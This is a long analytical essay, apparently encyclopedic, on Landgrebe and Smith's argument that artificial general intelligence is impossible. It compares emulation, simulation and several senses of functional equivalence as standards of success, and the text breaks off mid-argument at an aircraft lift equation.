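# Full Emulation and Functional Equivalence as Standards of Success for Artificial General Intelligence

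## The argument that artificial general intelligence is impossible

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) whose competence would be as broad and as good as a human's. Researchers disagree about when it might arrive and what would count as its arrival. On one view, an AGI must emulate the human brain, which means reproducing, to some depth, the process by which the brain produces intelligent behaviour. On the other view, a machine succeeds if it does as well as people do, by whatever means. Writers in this debate often call this functional equivalence, though the term is used loosely for several different things. The choice between these standards matters a good deal to the argument that AGI is impossible, because one of the most detailed recent versions of that argument is about what computers can emulate.

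*Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, argues that machines cannot have general intelligence at or above the human level. Landgrebe is a scientist and the founder of Cognotekt, a German company that sells AI systems for work such as insurance claims. Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, known for his work in ontology, the systematic classification of what exists. The book does not dismiss AI in general, and its last chapter is about what AI can still achieve.

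The book came out in August 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, as Hastings (2024) notes in *In Our Own Image*, her introduction to a symposium of nine papers on it. The second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the core argument and adds a chapter on the limits of physics. According to the publisher, it also shows how the argument applies to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT, which learn from huge bodies of text to continue a sequence of words. Landgrebe and Smith now treat AI systems as pieces of mathematics that cannot think, feel or will. They have also added material on practical intelligence, which is knowing how to do something as opposed to knowing that something is so. This matters for LLMs because, in their view, most of this know-how works below the level of consciousness and leaves no data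 for a machine to train on.

### Models, algorithms and complex systems

A model here means a mathematical description of a system that can be used to predict what the system will do. Astronomers can calculate the date of an eclipse long in advance from Newton's equations and the present positions and velocities of the planets. Landgrebe and Smith remark that plain English is enough to describe how a parrot forages, but that predicting what it will do requires a mathematical causal model.

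They want models that are "synoptic" and "adequate". The philosopher Jonathan Simon collects their definitions in his symposium paper, *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon, 2024). A synoptic model is one that people can use to engineer a system or part of one, or to emulate its behaviour. A model is adequate relative to a set of requirements if the thing built from it meets all of them. It may be inexact, as long as its errors make no difference to those requirements. How accurate the model must be therefore depends on what the machine is required to do, so the mathematical argument depends on the disputed standard of success.

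A Turing-computable algorithm is a finite list of unambiguous steps that a Turing machine could carry out. Alan Turing described this idealised computer in the 1930s. It reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, by fixed rules, and with enough tape and time it can compute anything that an ordinary digital computer can. A neural network is also such an algorithm once training has fixed its parameters. It is a very long formula that takes in numbers and puts out numbers, and Landgrebe and Smith count it as one more mathematical model. They are therefore indifferent to hardware, because a faster computer cannot make up for the lack of a good enough model.

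Complex systems are the ones for which, they think, nobody can. The word does not mean "complicated" here. A mechanical watch is complicated, but explicit equations capture what it does, which makes it a "logic system" in their vocabulary. Weather, economies and organisms are different. The book lists seven properties of complex systems, which Simon explains roughly as follows:

- **Evolutionary character:** the elements, the kinds of element and the boundary of the system change over time.
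- **Element-dependent interactions:** how the parts interact depends on what kind of parts they are, and a part can change its function.
- **Force overlay:** several of the basic physical forces act at once.
- **Non-ergodicity:** averages over the states open to the system do not predict its actual path.
- **Drivenness:** an outside supply of energy keeps the system from settling into equilibrium.
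- **Context dependence:** the interface between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting.
- **Chaos:** small differences at the start can grow into large ones.

Organisms, brains included, have all seven.

Non-ergodicity is the least familiar of these, and the newest restatement of the case relies mainly on it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) borrows an example from the physicist Ole Peters, in which a gamble multiplies a player's wealth each round by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by a factor of $\frac{1}{2}(1.5) + \frac{1}{2}(0.6) = 1.05$ per round. But the wealth of a single player who wins and loses equally often changes by a factor of $\sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.949$ per round. After a hundred rounds, the average is about 130 times the stake, while the typical player has about half a percent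 of the stake left. The average, though correct, is a very poor guide to what will happen to any one player.

They carry the thought over to machine learning. Training adjusts a model $f$ so as to make its average error small on $n$ known examples:

$$\text{training error} = \frac{L(f(x_1), y_1) + \dots + L(f(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

Here $L$ measures how far the model's output for an input, say $x_1$, is from the right answer $y_1$. The goal is a small expected error on future cases, and the formula is a reliable guide to that error only if future cases come from the same distribution as the examples. They argue that human life keeps producing cases from outside any distribution one could have sampled. On this view, LLMs are partial models of a complex system, good at producing mostly correct syntax but not models of human cognition as a whole. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and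 Smith (2023) had argued that a machine can at best partially emulate the mind, as a forecast partially emulates the weather.

Non-ergodicity does not seem to imply a shifting distribution. Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, but its odds never change, so a learner who watched enough rounds would get them right. The lack of a guarantee also does not prove failure. Still, the general worry is understandable, since people face situations that no record of the past prepares them for, and they often manage.

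### The argument step by step

In the foreword Landgrebe and Smith give a simplified version of the whole argument, with labels that are worth keeping. In paraphrase:

- **A1.** Building an AGI takes technology whose intelligence is at least comparable to that of human beings.
- **A2.** The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human neurocognitive system (the brain and nervous system, as the basis of thought) in software.
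- **B1.** Emulating a system's behaviour in software takes a mathematical model that makes the behaviour predictable.
- **B2.** Nobody can build models of this sort for complex systems.
- **B3.** The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
- **B4.** Therefore nobody can emulate it in software.
- **C.** Therefore an AGI is impossible.

The argument is valid, since B1, B2 and B3 entail B4, and B4 entails C when combined with A1 and A2. From C they rule out the Singularity, the supposed point at which machines improve themselves beyond human control, because only an AGI could start that process. They also apply the reasoning well below the human level and deny that anyone will engineer a machine with the general cognitive performance of a crow.

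The premises get very unequal treatment. B2 and B3 get two long chapters on complex systems and the mathematics available for them. The foreword addresses A2 in a parenthesis, according to which a later section and a later chapter consider and reject the alternatives to emulation.

### Perpetual motion and mathematical impossibility

Landgrebe and Smith compare C to the thesis that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine. A physicist can reject any design for such a machine without inspecting it, because the laws of thermodynamics rule out all of them. If C has the same standing, nobody needs to wait for the next AI system before judging whether AGI is possible. Landgrebe and Smith also use the comparison to answer a complaint they say they hear often, that sceptics about technology have a poor record. New engineering could overturn a prediction based only on past failures, but not one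 based on a law of nature.

Laws get revised, and mathematics may one day find new ways to model complex systems, but Landgrebe and Smith argue that this would take discoveries more far-reaching than the differential calculus, and that nothing of the kind is in sight. "We are not holding our breath," Smith said in *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (University at Buffalo, 2022).

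The book by Landgrebe and Smith distinguishes three senses of "impossible". Something is technically impossible if today's technology cannot do it (their example is controlled nuclear fusion that yields more energy than it consumes). It is physically impossible if it would break the laws of physics. A precisely stated problem is mathematically impossible to solve if, for purely mathematical reasons, it has no solution of the kind sought, however good the data, hardware or researchers. Landgrebe and Smith say they mainly mean this last sense. One of their examples is the halting problem, which is to find an algorithm that can tell, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever stop.

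It is not clear that the label fits B2. The proof for the halting problem covers all algorithms, including those nobody has thought of yet. For B2, Simon finds one short deductive argument in the book, which he thinks proves too much, and a long review of why each known kind of model falls short. Even a thorough review of known methods cannot rule out unknown ones. Their other example of mathematical impossibility is that no general formula gives the paths of several bodies that attract one another by gravity. Yet, as Simon points out, NASA approximated such paths well enough to land a probe on an asteroid and bring samples back to Earth.

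In the recent essay, Landgrebe and Smith still call their thesis "modal and universal", meaning that no machine will ever achieve AGI. But they do not claim that a complex system's dynamics would be uncomputable once known. They argue instead that nobody can obtain the equations, the parameters and the starting state, which for a brain would mean the quantum state of roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles. They call this "in-practice unobtainability". This appears to be a weaker claim than impossibility for a priori reasons, and closer to the technical sense of impossibility than the comparison with perpetual motion suggests.

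### Two standards in one definition

Landgrebe and Smith define an AGI as an AI with a level of intelligence "either equivalent to or greater than that of human beings", or one that is "able to cope with problems that arise in the world that surrounds human beings" about as adequately as humans do. A machine that met either condition would be an AGI and would prove C wrong.

A machine could satisfy one branch without clearly satisfying the other. It might run a household, deal with the tax office and calm a frightened child about as well as a competent adult, but by a process that in no way resembled human thought. It would satisfy the coping branch, but people could argue for a long time about whether its intelligence was equivalent to a human's.

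A1 mentions only intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith present A1 as a consequence of the definition, but it follows only if anything that copes as well as humans do has an intelligence comparable to theirs. They may well accept that. Elsewhere in the introduction they say that AGI research aims to produce something useful, and they define the requirement as competence in dealing with the reality in which humans live. (Coping also figures in a separate argument that Simon reconstructs from their work.) Yet they describe believers in AGI as hoping for more than either branch of the official definition requires, namely a computer that emulates and exceeds every expression of human intelligence, including consciousness, feelings and the will.

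On either branch, A1 states a standard of success and leaves the method open. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies better than an accountant, and nobody had to model the accountant to build it. A2 rules out that kind of success for general intelligence by claiming that "the only way" to match human intelligence is to emulate the system that produces it. This step looks more natural given Landgrebe and Smith's definition of AI as the application of mathematics to modelling, primarily, the functions of the human brain. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), the computer scientist William Rapaport does not start from that definition, and he doubts both that emulation is necessary and that it would have to be perfect.

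The argument needs A2 to get from B4 to C, because the impossibility of emulating the brain does not by itself show that a machine built without trying to emulate it is impossible. Whether A2 and B1 are plausible depends on what "emulation" means. If emulating the neurocognitive system means reproducing its process in detail, B1 is plausible, since one can hardly reproduce a process without a good model of it, but A2 becomes a bold claim about every possible design for an intelligent machine. If any machine with human-level competence counts as an emulation, A2 is true by definition, but B1 is harder to defend because it now implies that one must be able to predict people in order to match them. That is already doubtful for arithmetic, since people can build a calculator that matches human competence without being able to predict how a person will calculate. The argument works only if a single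 meaning of "emulation" makes both A2 and B1 true.

An impossibility argument does not need A2, and Landgrebe and Smith's own earlier one did not use it. Their *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) treats mastery of human dialogue as a requirement for any AGI and argues directly that no program could meet it, because nobody has an explicit mathematical model of dialogue to start from, and the models that machine learning produces do not extend to conversation in general. This makes the argument vulnerable to evidence, since anyone can talk to a machine and see how well it does.

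B2 is open to dispute, as the comparison with the halting problem suggests, but disputing it would not answer the question about standards. Simon grants, for the sake of argument, that some complex systems have no adequate and synoptic computational model, and making the same concession here isolates the role of A2. If B2 is true and the brain is one of the systems it covers, B4 follows, but whether C also follows depends on what an AGI has to be.

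## Emulation, simulation and functional equivalence

Both A2 and B1 depend on the word "emulation", which Landgrebe and Smith define in their book as "the imitation of the behaviour of an entity by means of another entity" (quoted in Rapaport). A simulation is a model that imitates how a process unfolds over time, so that someone can enter data about its initial state and infer data about its final state.

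Neither definition specifies how closely a copy's inner workings must match the original's. Rapaport takes "simulation" to require only the right result, and he takes the mention of mimicry to mean that an emulation must also imitate the intervening steps. His reading is sensible, since the two authors go on to discuss emulating a nervous system, but the wording hardly requires it. The definition of simulation mentions an unfolding process, while the definition of emulation mentions only behaviour, so a reader could easily take simulation to be the stricter standard.

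Definitions from other fields don't help much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* holds that no single definition of computer simulation is appropriate. In the narrowest sense it gives, a computer simulation is a program that explores the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model step by step. SimTK's *Emulation*, a glossary entry for engineers and biomedical researchers, repeats a NASA definition on which an emulation behaves like another system or appears to be it, so its inner workings don't matter.

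Rapaport's own definitions are clearer. He describes an agent's behaviour as a function $f$, a rule that assigns an output to each input. One agent simulates another's $f$-behaviour if it also computes $f$, by any method. It emulates that behaviour if it computes $f$ with the same algorithm as the other agent, and perhaps even the same data structures (formats for storing information). He treats simulation and emulation as the two ends of a spectrum.

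Rapaport's example of emulation is the universal Turing machine, a Turing machine that can do the work of any other. Landgrebe and Smith write that it "simulates" the other machine. Rapaport thinks that even by their own definition they should have written "emulates", because the universal machine holds a coded copy of the other machine's instructions on its tape and carries out those instructions. But it has to search its tape for each instruction, so it takes many steps that the original machine doesn't. Even this textbook emulation therefore copies a process at one level of description but not at the level below, so a claim of emulation is incomplete unless it states the level. Rapaport concedes that his terms remain vague, and he wonders in a footnote whether different sorting algorithms simulate or emulate one another.

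### Two ways to multiply 47 by 36

Suppose a person works out 47 × 36 by long multiplication. She multiplies 47 by 6 to get 282, multiplies 47 by 30 to get 1,410, and adds these to get 1,692. A machine works it out by repeated halving and doubling. It halves 36 until it reaches 1, dropping any remainder, and doubles 47 the same number of times:

| Halving | Doubling | Number in the halving column |
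|---|---|---|
| 36 | 47 | even |
| 18 | 94 | even |
| 9 | 188 | odd |
| 4 | 376 | even |
| 2 | 752 | even |
| 1 | 1,504 | odd |

It then adds the doubled numbers that stand beside an odd number, which gives 188 + 1,504 = 1,692. The method works because 36 = 4 + 32, and the odd rows pick out exactly these two powers of two:

$$47 \times 36 = (47 \times 4) + (47 \times 32) = 188 + 1{,}504 = 1{,}692$$

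Both methods give the right product for any two positive whole numbers, so nobody could tell from correct answers alone which method produced them. But the person's working contains 282 and 1,410, which never appear in the machine's. In Rapaport's terms, the machine simulates her multiplication without emulating it.

A second machine might also halve and double, but store its numbers in binary, where 36 is 100100. It halves a number by deleting the last digit and doubles one by adding a zero at the end. The two machines run the same algorithm on different data structures, so they are close to the emulation end of Rapaport's spectrum but not quite at it.

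In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr drew a related distinction between three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that lead from one to the other. The implementational level covers the physical machinery that carries out the steps. The person and the halving machine match at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic one. An electronic calculator that did long multiplication in decimal digits would match her at the first two levels but differ in its implementation. Whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed computer model of an entire brain, goes deeper than Rapaport's spectrum. It aims to reproduce in software some of what Marr would have placed at the implementational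 level, such as the activity of individual neurons.

### Weak and strong equivalence

Philosophers of psychology have called this a contrast between weak and strong equivalence since Jerry Fodor drew the distinction in the 1960s. Two procedures are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. Strong equivalence also requires their intermediate steps to correspond. David Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, defines it for two weakly equivalent procedures $P_1$ and $P_2$. Every intermediate state of a system running $P_1$ must have exactly one counterpart in the same system running $P_2$, and whenever $P_1$ leads from one state to another, $P_2$ must lead from the first state's counterpart to the second's.

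Buller illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. A computer that receives the numbers 1 to 6 gives back 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126. Either of these rules would produce that result:

$$T_1:\quad (n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)(n-5) + n$$

$$T_2:\quad (n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)(n-5) + (2n - n)$$

Flanagan called the rules functionally equivalent and was willing to accept both as explanations of what the computer does. Buller objects that "functionally equivalent" is ambiguous here. The rules are weakly equivalent, since they agree for every $n$, but a computer that follows $T_2$ calculates $2n$ and then subtracts $n$, which a computer that follows $T_1$ never does. They can't both be true descriptions of how the computer works internally. The example also shows that a short test can mislead even about weak equivalence, since anyone who had tried only the numbers 1 to 5 would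 have thought that the computer simply repeated its input.

In *Constraining Functional Architecture*, Zenon Pylyshyn (1984) thinks that a claim of strong equivalence needs both a mapping between states and independent evidence about the "functional architecture", the set of operations that a system performs without any further cognitive steps. Some machines can fetch a stored symbol by its name in one operation. Turing's original machine can't, because it stores its symbols along a tape. It can imitate the operation with a series of smaller steps, but on Pylyshyn's account, only the imitated architecture then runs the algorithm directly. So whether a person and a machine follow the same algorithm depends partly on what counts as a single step for each. Commercial computers have the basic operations that suited their designers, and a model of thought isn't strongly equivalent to human thought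 just because it runs on one.

If two systems give the same answers, we need other evidence to tell whether they follow the same steps, and psychologists have often used response times. Someone who multiplies by halving and doubling should find 47 × 32 easy, since it takes five doublings and no addition. She should find 47 × 31 harder, because every number in the halving column (31, 15, 7, 3, 1) is odd, so she has to add five numbers at the end. For someone who uses long multiplication, 31 should be no harder than 32. Response times might therefore reveal the method even if every answer was correct.

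Mistakes are also evidence of the method a person used. Someone who does long multiplication and forgets that the 3 in 36 stands for 30 will add 282 and 141 and get 423. It is hard to see how halving and doubling would produce that number. Pylyshyn describes similar research on children's subtraction, including BUGGY, a model that John Seely Brown and Richard Burton developed in the 1970s. The researchers had only the children's errors, without response times or reports of what the children were thinking. To explain mistakes that looked random and silly, they had to assume many very detailed rules and subprocesses. For instance, a child who answers 45 to 52 − 17 may be subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column.

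Psychologists also ask people to think aloud, or record their eye and hand movements, to catch intermediate states. Pylyshyn warns that people leave out steps when they think aloud and sometimes invent a tidy account afterwards. He also argues that an operation belongs to the architecture only if it doesn't change in a rule-governed way with what the person believes or wants. If it does, it must itself be explained in terms of thought, so it can't be one of the basic operations that such explanations start from.

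Response times are easy to overinterpret. Buller describes a 1966 experiment in which Saul Sternberg showed people a list of one to six digits for 1.2 seconds, waited two seconds, and then asked whether a particular digit had been on the list. Response times rose in proportion to the length of the list, which suggested that people scanned it in memory rather than taking it in all at once. But the times didn't depend on the digit's position in the list, which seemed to mean that people kept scanning to the end even after they had found it, a surprisingly inefficient procedure. Buller concludes that one can't assume the brain uses the simplest algorithm for a task. Dawson (2022), in *Cognitive Architectures*, instead uses Sternberg's results to show how psychologists can infer different processes from the same data. A process that compared all the digits at once, but slowed down as their number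 grew, could also produce times that rose with the length of the list.

Buller has a more general doubt about such evidence. He argues that it can favour one algorithm over another only if each type of computational state corresponds to a type of brain state. This seems plausible for timings, since a longer list of steps predicts a longer time only if one knows something about how long the brain takes over each kind of step. He concludes that psychologists can't work out the mind's algorithms without also studying the brain.

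Strong equivalence is therefore an awkward standard for AGI. Nobody knows which algorithms people use for most of what they do, so engineers might build a machine that met the standard and be unable to show that it did.

### Three meanings of "functional equivalence"

Flanagan is not alone in using the phrase loosely. Rapaport writes that the goal of AGI is to create something functionally equivalent to the brain, and he also uses "functional equivalence" for computing the same mathematical function. Stevan Harnad, in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, attributes to Turing a criterion of "total functional equivalence and indistinguishability". Functionalists in the philosophy of mind care about the organisation of internal states. At least three different conditions on a machine $M$ and a human $H$ go by the name, and it helps to write them out. Let $D$ be a set of situations, where a situation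 includes whatever has already happened that bears on the response. (A person's answer to "And then?" depends on the conversation so far.)

Performance parity is relative to a measure. If $S$ is the average score over the situations in $D$, then $M$ has performance parity with $H$ when

$$S(M) \ge S(H)$$

Nothing in this condition concerns how $M$ gets its score, or which situations it gets wrong.

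Behavioural equivalence requires that $M$ respond as $H$ does everywhere in $D$:

$$M(x) = H(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } D$$

This is weak equivalence applied to a person and a machine. $M(x)$ must match $H(x)$ even where $H$ is wrong. People don't always respond to the same kind of situation in the same way, so a more realistic version would require $M$ to give each possible response with the same probability as $H$.

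Role equivalence requires a one-to-one correspondence $\varphi$ between the relevant internal states of $H$ and those of $M$. If input $x$ causes $H$ to give output $y$ and go from state $s$ to state $s'$, then $x$ must cause $M$ to give output $y$ and go from state $\varphi(s)$ to state $\varphi(s')$. Functionalism in the philosophy of mind relies on this notion. A functionalist holds that pain, for example, is whatever state is typically caused by injury and in turn causes wincing, a wish for it to stop and worry about what is wrong. A state made of something other than neurons could play the same role.

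In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers formulates a similar idea as a thesis of computational sufficiency, which states that the right kind of computational structure is enough for having a mind. He notes that some critics deny that computation could reproduce certain human abilities, while others, such as John Searle, deny that a computer that reproduced them would thereby have a mind. Only the first objection applies to AGI in the sense of human-level competence.

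### Which standard implies which

For a fixed set of situations, and with some qualifications, the standards form a chain from strongest to weakest:

$$\text{same algorithm} \Rightarrow \text{role equivalence} \Rightarrow \text{behavioural equivalence} \Rightarrow \text{performance parity}$$

If $M$ runs the same algorithm as $H$, each state that the algorithm defines in $H$ has a counterpart in $M$ with the same causes and effects, so the two are role equivalent with respect to those states. Role equivalence does not imply that they run the same algorithm, because it may hold only for a coarser set of states. For example, a person and a machine might both do long multiplication and write down the same numbers in the same order, but to find 7 × 6, the person recalls 42 from memory while the machine adds up six sevens. Their states correspond if one counts only the steps on paper, but they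 follow different procedures to find each product. Role equivalence therefore needs a stated level of detail, just as emulation does. Functionalists usually have in mind states with everyday or psychological names, such as beliefs and desires, and two systems might match in all of these while differing greatly in the steps between them.

Role equivalence implies behavioural equivalence if $M$ and $H$ start in corresponding states, because the correspondence preserves outputs. The converse is false. Long multiplication and halving with doubling always give the same product, but for 47 × 36 they share no intermediate results. A more extreme counterexample is a program that would hold a conversation by looking up each reply in an immense table. McDermott (2013) examines such a program in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*.

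Behavioural equivalence implies performance parity on any measure that depends only on outputs, since the same outputs earn the same score. (If speed matters, response time has to count as part of the output.) The converse is false. If a person gets 95% of 1,000 multiplication problems right and a machine gets 99% right, the machine has performance parity. But the person makes 50 mistakes and the machine only 10, so their answers differ on at least 40 problems. To be behaviourally equivalent to her, the machine would have to get the same 50 problems wrong, with the same wrong answers. Even a machine that scored exactly 95% would not be equivalent if its mistakes were different. Once a machine is better than the person, improving its score further raises the minimum number of problems on which they differ, from 40 at 99% to 50 at 100%.

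Performance parity falls outside Rapaport's spectrum because even the weakest standard on it requires computing the same function. If $f$ describes what the person in the example actually does, including her mistakes, the machine that is right 99% of the time doesn't even simulate her. If $f$ is multiplication, then strictly speaking neither of them computes it. Yet Rapaport needs something like performance parity for his discussion of self-driving cars. He suggests that the best future cars might have fewer of the accidents that human drivers have but also introduce new kinds, and that what matters is whether the total number of serious accidents is lower. Such a car would not simulate a human driver by his definition. His case against Landgrebe and Smith therefore seems to rest on a weaker standard than simulation, although he says simulation is the goal of many, if not most, AI researchers.

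A standard's place in the chain doesn't determine how hard it is to meet in practice, because $D$ can be large or small. Performance parity on everything people do would be a far greater achievement than behavioural equivalence at noughts and crosses. Harnad's hierarchy of Turing tests varies both the range of behaviour and the depth of the comparison. The lowest level, t1, covers only toy fragments of what people can do. T2 is the ordinary Turing test, in which the machine has to match a person in everything a pen-pal could do in writing, and T3 adds everything a robot could do with senses and a body. T4 extends the comparison to the fine detail of internal function. The machine in the multiplication example reaches t1 at best, however well it scores.

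Impossibility carries over only from weaker standards to stronger ones. If no machine could reach performance parity across the range of human tasks, none could be behaviourally equivalent to a person across that range, or role equivalent, or run the same algorithm. But even if no machine could run the brain's algorithm, one might still meet the weaker standards. The coping branch of Landgrebe and Smith's definition of AGI is a form of performance parity, so B4 can rule it out only together with A2.

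### Equivalent to whom?

The symbol $H$ makes it look as though any human would do. But people differ in what they know, how fast they think and which mistakes they make, and they often disagree. No machine can be behaviourally equivalent to two people who would give different answers to the same question. Rapaport presses the point against the idea of a complete model of human cognition, since there is no generic brain and one would have to choose somebody's in particular. (He quotes the philosopher Stewart Shapiro, who asks of a similar claim which sort of human it is about.) An emulator might aim instead at the behaviour of a typical brain, and Simon separates this type-level goal from the token-level goal of reproducing one individual's history in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*

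Averaging people's responses doesn't give a workable standard of behavioural equivalence, because if half the population would answer a question with "yes" and the other half with "no", there is no average answer for a machine to give. A better standard might be to call the machine equivalent if its responses differ from those of a randomly chosen person no more than two randomly chosen people's responses differ from each other. This would allow the machine some individuality, and might even allow a machine that made no mistakes to pass. If two people each get 5% of the problems wrong, and never the same ones, they differ from each other on 10% of the problems and from the faultless machine on only 5%. But if most people make the same mistakes, they differ less from each other than from the faultless machine, so it would fail.

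Rapaport reports a simpler suggestion from his colleague Stuart C. Shapiro, a computer scientist (not the philosopher Stewart Shapiro). Shapiro suggests that human-level intelligence is a range and that an AGI only has to fall within it. Rapaport adds that some level of simulation is a more reasonable goal for this purpose than detailed emulation. Shapiro's suggestion removes the need to choose one person to copy. It also fits how people ordinarily talk about human ability, since nobody thinks a new acquaintance must match some particular person to count as intelligent.

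Shapiro's suggestion doesn't specify where the human range begins. If it includes newborn babies, almost any working program is within it on some measures, so the reference group should presumably be narrower, such as healthy adults. Even then, a machine might do each task only as well as the adult who is worst at it. It would be within the human range on every task, but would probably be less capable overall than any actual adult, because someone who is hopeless at arithmetic is usually decent at something else. Another machine might multiply far better than anyone alive but be unable to fold a shirt. Shapiro's suggestion doesn't include a way to weigh different abilities against one another, which is needed to judge whether either machine falls within the range of human intelligence as a whole.

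## Whether emulating the brain is the only route

A2 rules out every route to AGI except emulating the brain. That is a sweeping claim for one premise, since it has to hold even for designs that nobody has thought of yet.

### Landgrebe and Smith's reasons

People are the only known example of human-level intelligence, so anyone trying to engineer it seems to have nothing else to copy. In *Sam Harris and the Myth of Machine Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith stress how little anyone knows about this example. Brain imaging does not show the atoms and ions inside a neuron. Even if it did, they think, nobody could derive general laws from the data, because the details differ between organisms.

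They also hold that engineers need a mathematical model before they can build anything. In Dormehl's *Why AI will never rule the world* (2022), an interview with both men, Smith argues that because nobody can model intelligence mathematically, machines cannot emulate it, and that they therefore will not become intelligent. His last step relies on A2, which he leaves unstated. Landgrebe reasoned the same way in business. When customers asked him to build chatbots, he told them that chatbots wouldn't work, because nobody could model that type of system properly.

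The book's conclusion presupposes that an AGI would run on a computer, but Landgrebe and Smith also deny that anyone could engineer another sort of complex system with a new, non-human kind of intelligence. Szczęch (2024), in *Jobst Landgrebe, Barry Smith, Why Machines Will Never Rule The World*, a chapter-by-chapter review in Polish, reports that they reject whole brain emulation and the cognitive enhancement of human beings in chapter 12. In chapter 9 they reply to two arguments by David Chalmers. The first is that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it, and that AI will be the result. The second, which does not rely on emulation, is that evolution produced human intelligence, so people should be able to produce it too. According to Szczęch, they object that the second argument appeals to an equivalence that does not hold, presumably the one between evolution and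 engineering.

Szczęch finds a further argument in chapter 3, where Landgrebe and Smith say that human intelligence is not algorithmic, while any AI is a logic system however people build it. If that were established, the route to AGI would no longer matter and the argument would not need A2. But the claim that no algorithm can be intelligent is at least as contentious as C, and it does not follow from the difficulty of modelling brains.

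### What engineers need a model of

The argument from engineering, the most practical of these, is that an engineer needs a mathematical model. She may well need a model of the thing she is building, but she doesn't need one of whatever already does the job. If she is building a computer program, she always has a mathematical model of it, because on Landgrebe and Smith's own view the program is one. Their requirement would stop her only if her program had to be a copy of the brain, which A2 was supposed to establish.

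Builders probably do not need to be able to predict the behavior of what they build, either. Rapaport mentions the steam engine, which Landgrebe and Smith themselves cite as a system that resists mathematical analysis. Thomas Newcomen had a steam engine pumping water out of a mine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of such engines.

In an otherwise admiring review of the book in the *Journal of Knowledge Structures & Systems*, Walid Saba (2022) makes this his main objection, alongside the possibility of new mathematics. He recalls a remark by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, that people can build systems they cannot understand. Saba's example is a program in McCarthy's language LISP that rewrites itself as it runs. He says that nobody can model such a program mathematically, which seems too strong, since its text and the rules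 of the language already describe it completely. But the halting problem does rule out a general method for predicting what programs will do, which is enough for his purpose. For example, someone with a little training can write a program that searches for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture about numbers and stops if it finds one, and can understand every line without being able to say whether the program will ever stop.

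Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous entry in the blog's reviewing contest, also points out that people often build things they don't understand. The reviewer suggests, half seriously, that the book's arguments count more against formal guarantees of an AI's safety than against AI itself. I think this is at least partly the right way to think about what predictive models are for. A bridge may stand even if nobody did the calculations, but people would have less reason to trust it.

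### Brain, neurocognitive system and intelligence

Rapaport begins his reply with the aim of AI research, which he takes to be finding out how much of cognition is computable, including perception, reasoning, learning and the use of language. Researchers pick one of these abilities, see how closely a program can approach it, and add others as they go. Copying a brain might be one way to make progress, though perhaps a hopeless one, but it is not the aim. He quotes a remark attributed to McCarthy: "I don't care about biology. I care about intelligence." Landgrebe and Smith themselves define AI in terms of modelling the functions of the brain, and Rapaport observes that this definition, read literally, leaves open whether something other than a brain could perform them.

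He also notices that the wording of the argument changes. Landgrebe and Smith first call the brain a complex system, and A2 then requires an emulation of the "neurocognitive system". In the parenthesis after A2, they promise to deal with strategies that don't involve "emulating human intelligence". If these three terms mean the same thing, the brain is the same thing as intelligence, and AI researchers can no longer ask whether something without a brain could be intelligent.

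Some of this is defensible, since "neurocognitive system" may just mean the parts of the brain that matter to thought, as opposed to those that regulate the heartbeat. Rapaport suggests this reading, though he doubts that anyone could separate the two so neatly, and Astral Codex Ten's reviewer likewise finds it unclear how much of the brain one would have to emulate to get intelligence alone. The move from the system to intelligence is harder to defend. Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as a capability, but B3 is about the system that has it. A capability has no moving parts or shifting boundary, so the seven properties of complex systems don't apply to it in any obvious way. Inferring "nobody can reproduce the capability" from "nobody can emulate the system" requires assuming that nothing else could have the capability.

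Szczęch similarly objects that machines imitate the results of thinking rather than the activity, so a real AI need not be built like a brain.

### The ladder and the feathers

Rapaport compares the argument to the claim that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough. No ladder is long enough, but a rocket can reach the moon. The comparison shows clearly that the argument depends on A2, because the limits of one route rule out success only if there is no other. It doesn't show that there is another route to intelligence, and Rapaport's own candidates are tentative. He mentions combining machine learning with programs that represent common sense in explicit symbols, and Turing's idea of bringing up a machine like a child, which he says would need a new theory of learning. He allows that the combination might be another short ladder, though perhaps one that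 people need to climb into the rocket.

Landgrebe and Smith claim that AGI is impossible, so they have to rule out routes other than emulating the brain, which are the rockets in this comparison. Rapaport only has to show that they haven't done so. The comparison is much less useful for judging how likely AGI is.

Rapaport takes the flight analogy from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who said in the 1970s that a thinking machine would not require a full understanding of man. "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly," he said. Aeroplanes are an actual counterexample to the general principle that people can reproduce a natural ability only by copying the organism that has it. If A2 rested on that principle, it would be false.

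But the analogy depends on a feature of flight that intelligence may lack. To fly level at a steady speed, an aircraft needs lift equal to its weight:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho v^2 S\, C_L = mg$$

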